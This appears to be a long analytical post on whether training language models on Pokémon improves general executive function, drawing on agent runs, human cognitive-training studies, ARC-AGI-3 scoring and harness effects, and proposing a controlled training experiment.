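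The model might have guessed the rival's choice, but the name and location of the parcel must have come from its training. The prompt had instructed the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. The model did give priority to what was on the screen, but it still used plot details from training.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already name the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them, according to Engadget. On its first run, Gemini got further than an early Claude model because it recalled that the way out of one city was past a small tree on the east side. Walkthroughs seem to give the models the outline of the plot and the rough location of important items, but they help much less with individual puzzles, as Claude's 50,000 steps in Silph Co. suggest.

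A player that knows the story does not have to work out what to do next, and can spend its effort on doing it. The player still has to remember which parts are finished, cope with unexpected losses and find a way round obstacles. For example, Fable 5's notes record that when its strongest Pokémon was running low on attacks, the model decided to avoid all battles until it reached a Pokémon Center.

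A harness can reveal very little about the game and still include advice on when to switch approach. This harness's prompt instructed the model not to keep repeating a failed action, to try something different after a few failures, and to treat any note that it was stuck as a guess to be tested. The blogger had added the warning about notes after a smaller model wrote that it could not move in any direction and then treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns.

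This was one run by one person, and it covered only the start of the game. The blogger claims that the game kept running while the model thought. That is hard to reconcile with the prompt, in which the model was told that the game advanced only when it acted, and with the game's clock, which moved about 19 minutes in nearly seven hours. The blogger used that clock to estimate that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns, but at 19 minutes per 2,000 turns, the 25 hours a person needs would come to about 158,000 turns and $5,800. The finding about Oak's Parcel does not depend on these estimates, and anyone can check the note in the public logs.

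### A Pokémon game without a walkthrough

The blogger also ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese. Over 763 turns and three restarts, the model never got across the road outside the first town. Its general idea of the errand was right, but it seemed to recall much less detail about Crystal than about FireRed. This comparison is weak because the games differ in other ways, and a difficult stretch of road could have produced the same result.

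In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze ran a better test, giving Fable 5 a fan-made game built on FireRed in which the player is a recruit in Team Rocket, the criminal gang from the original. The game came out in January 2026 and was probably almost absent from the model's training text. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
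| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output per turn (tokens) | 257 | 461 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

The model got about a third as far while writing nearly twice as much. It learned from the screen how the new game worked, kept a list of dead ends, and won a rematch after writing a plan for it, but it could not work out where the story would continue. At turn 456 it described a building that looked like a Pokémon Center and walked past it. More than a thousand turns later, a character in the game sent it to that Pokémon Center, and it did not recognize this as the building it had described. Shortly before the run ended, it was still guessing where the building might be.

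qingze thinks the bottleneck is turning pictures into a map, not memory or strategy. But one line in the notes at turn 456 would have helped, so remembering what might matter later was probably part of the problem. The comparison has other weaknesses, which qingze partly acknowledges. The new game begins in a confusing warehouse, while FireRed begins in a small village, so it might have been slower even for a player who had read a guide. And the model was not starting from nothing, because battles, menus and much of the scenery work as they do in FireRed.

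qingze also concludes that any special training Fable 5 may have had on Pokémon does not transfer to an unseen game. The run can't show that. It would take a version of Fable 5 without the training, playing the same fan-made game, to find out whether the training had helped.

### Whether any laboratory trained on Pokémon

Models have certainly been trained on text about Pokémon, since they can describe its plot, and probably on pictures of it too. ChristianKl's claim concerns a different kind of training, in which a model is rewarded for progress in the game.

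Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not trained to play Pokémon, according to Engadget, but the evidence about later models is only indirect. Claude's gradual progress suggests that they weren't either, as does Anthropic's decision to keep its harness simple even after Google and OpenAI had finished first. A company that wanted to win at Pokémon could also have trained for it much earlier than 2026. But the livestream was a well-known display of Anthropic's models, which gave the company a reason to train for it. Gradual progress in Red is also weak evidence about Fable 5, which finished FireRed under quite different conditions.

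Karten's post implied that Fable 5 had such training, but he gave no evidence. qingze noticed that Fable 5 remembers FireRed far more precisely than a 27-billion-parameter model, which named three starter Pokémon from two other games in the series. But larger models remember more of everything, so this isn't evidence of special training either.

qingze proposes giving several companies' models a quiz on obscure details of FireRed. If only Claude did well, that would point to something unusual in its training data. But the quiz would test knowledge of facts, and a model can learn those from websites without ever playing. A model could also practise the game for millions of steps without learning which Pokémon a minor trainer uses first. To settle the question, the companies would have to say which games they used in training. Google has done so for SIMA 2, but that was a separate agent and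 not the one that finished Pokémon Blue.

If no laboratory rewarded these models for playing Pokémon, training on other things was enough to let them finish it. ChristianKl doubted transfer in the other direction, from Pokémon to other tasks. Both better vision and better note-keeping carried over to the game, but only note-keeping has much to do with executive function. Anthropic reports a similar gain in the card game Slay the Spire, where access to saved notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

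Minecraft generates a new world each time, so a remembered route is no use. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that in autumn 2026 four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the dragon at the end of the game in just over 27 hours. Google's researchers gave them the goal and a standard library for controlling a player, but no roles, strategy or tools made for the task. The agents divided up the work, wrote 2,783 programs and warned each other of dangers.

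They had surely read a lot about how to beat the dragon, so they did not have to discover the main steps. But no guide could have told them where anything was in that world, or what to do when a teammate died carrying something they needed. They died 605 times along the way.

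## How to test whether training built a general skill

Psychologists have long studied whether practising one mental task makes people better at others. In the late 1970s, William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained Steve Faloon to listen to a string of digits and repeat it in order. Ericsson remembers Faloon as a thoroughly typical undergraduate in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that Faloon's span grew from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

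Faloon's digit span grew elevenfold, but his span for letters stayed at about six. Digit span is a common test of working memory, so testing him only on digits could have given the false impression that his working memory had grown as much. Faloon was a long-distance runner and had learned to hear groups of digits as running times, which he could not do with letters. For example, he heard 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile.

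Chase and Ericsson later proposed that experts store such groups in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly enough for it to serve as extra working memory. This extra capacity exists only where the person has the relevant knowledge, so practice had changed what the digit test measured.

The letter test was informative because Faloon still had to hold a list in mind but could no longer use the running times to do it. A similar test for a Pokémon agent would put it in a cave it has never seen, where it would still have to remember which ladders lead nowhere.

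### What practice does for people

*Evaluating Weaknesses of “Perceptual-Cognitive Training” and “Brain Training” Methods in Sport* describes a 2010 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues in which 11,430 people trained online for six weeks on tasks meant to improve reasoning, memory, planning, visuospatial skills and attention. They improved at those tasks but not at untrained ones, even when the untrained tasks were closely related.

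*Online games training aging brains* criticises that study because many participants did not keep up the training. Its own experiment with games found modest gains in inhibition and inductive reasoning. It found no benefit on two tests each of task shifting, working-memory span and divided attention, so even this fairly favourable result covered only part of executive function.

Near transfer is easier to find. In *Transfer after Working Memory Updating Training*, Waris, Soveri and Laine (2015) randomly assigned 31 young adults to train on either three working-memory tasks or three computer games that made little demand on working memory. Both groups trained for about 11 hours over five weeks. The memory group gained most on an n-back task, in which people judge whether the current item matches the one n steps earlier. It gained less on other updating tests and still less on tests of working-memory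 capacity.

Some experiments have found far transfer. In *N‐back training and transfer effects revealed by behavioral responses and EEG*, young adults did ten sessions of n-back training and then improved on Raven's matrices, a pattern test of fluid intelligence. But the comparison group did no training, so the trained group may have done better partly because its members expected to improve or were more used to concentrating at a screen.

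In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues pooled 87 publications on working-memory training. They found gains on memory tests similar to the training tasks, but no convincing far transfer (gains on dissimilar tasks) when the control group also did an activity. The evidence on video games is more disputed. In 2018, Benoit Bediou and colleagues found a moderate benefit from training on fast action games, while Giovanni Sala and colleagues, using a different selection of studies, found little or none.

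Some of the best evidence for broader transfer comes from a large randomised trial at Lumos Labs, a company that sells brain training. In *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*, Hardy, Nelson and colleagues (2015) argued that earlier studies had used too few exercises, too few people or too little training. In their trial, people who practised a varied set of exercises improved modestly more on a battery of tests than people who did crosswords. The company's interest in the result is a reason for caution, and better test scores do not show that people coped better with everyday tasks. Still, the result fits the idea that variety in training matters.

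### Where the comparison with models fails

These results don't establish what training does to a model. The adults in these studies had used their executive functions for decades before they trained for a few weeks. Even if the training added little to an ability they already had, long experience might still build that ability in a network that starts without it. Models can also train for much longer. Waris and colleagues' participants trained for 11 hours, while Whidden's Pokémon agents trained for about five years of game time.

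Training can also damage a model's other skills more than practice usually damages a person's. The Qwen model trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, became noticeably worse at querying databases, which does not happen to people who take up the puzzle.

Models are in one respect easier to study than people, because researchers can make identical copies of a model and train each one differently. They can also freeze a copy's weights and clear its memory, so that taking a test once does not help it the second time.

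In studies of people, an active control group helps separate the effect of training from the effects of motivation and expectation. Tests of language models still need one, because a model may improve by learning to put its answers in the right place, or because almost any reward makes it use its existing habits more often. A second copy of the model, given the same amount of RL on a different task, can serve as the control because it would share many of these side effects.

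Task impurity, the problem that every executive test also measures other abilities, applies to models too. Suppose a model can solve a puzzle only if it reads the grid correctly and then plans correctly. If it reads the grid correctly 60% of the time and plans correctly 50% of the time, it solves 30% of the puzzles. Training that raised its grid-reading accuracy to 90% would raise its score to 45% without improving its planning. If researchers also tested it on the same puzzles described in words it always understood, it would score 50% both before and after training, showing that only its grid reading had improved.

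A single extra test will not rule out every alternative explanation, so psychologists use several tests for each ability and look for a gain shared across them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) applies methods from research on animal minds to trained agents. When an animal passes a test, researchers consider its previous training and look for other ways it could have solved the task. They use a battery of tests to build a profile of its abilities instead of a single score.

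### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

All these tests measure what a model can do after training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can get almost any level of skill by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this standard, a player who learns to finish Pokémon Red in a few days is far more intelligent than one that needs years of simulated play, even if both eventually play equally well.

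The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 to measure this efficiency. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a square. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If there was one no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

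A model's score on a level depends on the number of actions it takes, a, compared with a human baseline, h:

> level score = (h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The scoring caps the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience of the game the model needed, not how much computing it used.

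ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Models have improved very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
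| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | Official, without tools |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Not specified |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0 | Not specified |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The November scores may depend on harnesses that do more to preserve the model's memory, so the increase from 62.7% to 100% is not a reliable measure of two months of progress.

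### What the two harnesses measure

Astra's two September scores differ because of how much information each harness keeps for it. With the Standard harness, the model has to choose what to write down for its next turn. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

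OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI argues that the second arrangement is fairer because its models train and work that way. ARC Prize prefers to compare all models through the same simple interface, and now reports both scores. The Standard score depends heavily on whether the model can keep useful notes, while the adapter score mostly shows whether it can discover rules and plan when software manages much of its memory. A test of whether training made a model better at maintaining its own memory should therefore not use a harness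 that does most of the maintenance.

Comparing scores across harnesses can also make a model's progress look larger than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many articles, including one from the same site, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

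A harness can also contain strategies that its designers worked out from the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one developed at Duke University. In another game it scored 0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. But it does not list either game among the three available to the researchers. The example therefore seems to show uneven transfer rather than none, since the harness helped greatly in one new game and not at all in another.

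Tuning to the public games is still a risk. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed joystick movements on the Atari. In the foundation's competition, one prize-winning entrant found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones (ARC Prize, 2026).

### When training targets the test

A developer can make a test's results misleading without seeing its questions, by using knowledge of what the test involves when choosing how to train a model. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". They do not consider it cheating, since there is nothing wrong with teaching a model mathematics because people will test it on mathematics. But one model can then outscore another simply because it was trained more on that type of question.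 They propose giving every model the same relevant training before comparing them.

The two earlier ARC tests, which use still puzzles instead of games, offer a recent example. The model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers, which people see as colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not name the test or explain the colours, but the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which is the correct code. It had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material, though this doesn't show whether it had seen the hidden puzzles or how much the familiarity raised its score.

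*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a laboratory could have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles would be very different from puzzles the model had practised. Hiding the test puzzles does not prevent this if they are of the same kind as the public ones, so ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public games.

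In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% and 81.7% on the two older puzzle tests but only 2.55% on the new test, which uses interactive games. Practice with similar puzzles could explain part of this gap, but interactive games may also be much harder for a small model.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may also reflect narrow training. Anthropic has not explained why Claude Opus 5 improved so much, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. If a laboratory trained its model on thousands of similar games, a high score would show near transfer from those games and reveal much less about how the model learns something new.

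Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, changed its index in autumn 2026 to include many secret tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. The drop looks like the result of training on familiar tests, but the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, which may have made them harder.

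### An experiment on the claim itself

ARC-AGI-3 tests finished models, whereas ChristianKl's claim is about what one training run adds. Testing it requires identical copies of one base model and different training for each:

| Copy | Training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pokémon Red only | |
| B | Many different games | Whether variety matters |
| C | Programming | Whether ChristianKl's alternative works better |
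| D | None | Whether training on Pokémon changed anything |

A fifth copy could train on Pokémon with random rewards. If it improved as much as copy A, learning to make progress in Pokémon could not explain the improvement.

The trained copies should each receive the same amount of compute. They will still make different numbers of attempts, because one run of Pokémon takes as long as a great many programming problems, so the researchers should report both compute and attempts. Copies B and C also need a steady supply of new problems and the chance to act on feedback, both of which GlyphBench's programming problems lacked.

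Each type of training needs several runs, because two runs with the same settings can produce different models. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, and each type of training gets five runs, the standard error of the difference between two types' average scores is 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points. A difference smaller than about 4.4 points could easily be chance.

All the copies should use the same plain harness during the tests, with a file for notes but no critic, map or advice about getting unstuck. Following Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the researchers could first give every copy, including D, the same short practice with the controls and answer format. This practice should not include replanning or recovering from mistakes.

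The tests should measure each ability both in an unfamiliar game and in a setting that looks nothing like a game:

| Ability | In a new game | In a programming job |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | A bridge on the planned route collapses | A library the program relies on stops working |
| Goal-switching | The player must leave one errand for another, then return | An urgent fault interrupts the job |
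| Memory upkeep | A door in the notes as locked is now open | A file in the notes as finished no longer works |
| Escape from loops | A move that used to work has no effect | The same command keeps producing the same error |

Each test also needs a version where nothing goes wrong, because comparing the two versions removes much of the effect of better vision or more efficient movement. Suppose a model takes 40 actions to cross a map normally and 100 when the bridge collapses. After training, it takes 25 actions normally and 85 with the collapse. It is faster in both versions, but the collapse still adds 60 actions, so there is no sign that it has become better at replanning.

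Some of the tests for loops should reward persistence, for example with a door that opens on only one try in ten. Otherwise, a model could score well by giving up at the first difficulty, as Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did when it abandoned whole caves.

Choosing how closely the tests should resemble the training is difficult. If the training tasks directly show how to do the test, a model may improve by copying a procedure. If the two have nothing in common, a lack of improvement reveals little, because the training offered nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, puts five training tasks and five test tasks in the same environment, and the test tasks combine rules from the training tasks in new ways. Pokémon gives a player reasons to replan and update notes, so the tests can require both with different rules and scenery.

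The researchers should also check whether the test overlaps with the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. People outside the laboratory that trained a base model usually can't run this check on all of its training data, so the safest tests are ones written after the base model was finished.

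The base model should start with middling scores, because a real change could go unnoticed if its scores were already close to zero or 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the strongest models now score close to 100% and many smaller ones score close to zero. To show that the tests can detect an improvement, the researchers could train another copy of the base model directly on replanning and similar problems and confirm that its scores rise.

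### What the results would mean

If copy A became much better at Pokémon but did no better than copy D on the held-out tests, that would support ChristianKl's doubt. If copy B or C improved on those tests, that would also support training on more varied problems. If none of the copies improved, there might have been too little training.

If copy A improved on all four abilities, in programming as well as in games, training on one game would have been enough to improve executive function in that model. ChristianKl's claim would still be true as worded but would matter much less in practice, especially if the result held for other base models and games.

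If copy A improved in new games but not in programming, that would be near transfer, which could come from familiarity with maps and menus. If every trained copy improved, including the one with random rewards, that would suggest the gain was a side effect of RL.

Researchers could also run Chollet's kind of test on the same copies by training each one on a new game and recording how much practice it needed to reach a fixed score. If copy A needed less practice than copy D even in a game quite unlike Pokémon, copy A would have become better at learning games. A test with frozen weights could miss that improvement.

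No widely known study has combined all these parts. *GlyphBench* comes close, but it did not train a copy of the model on a single game, and most of its tests were separate questions. Among the single-game experiments with language models, only *SPIRAL* also trained a matching copy on multiple games, and it used just three. None of these experiments tested long tasks in which a model has to maintain its own notes.

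Cost is one obstacle, since each type of training needs several long runs. A smaller experiment could stop at the second badge and use an open model with a few billion parameters. Karten says his group has already trained a model of about that size on games, so much of the training is probably feasible. The group could start by giving the same non-game tests to that model and to the version from before it was trained on games.
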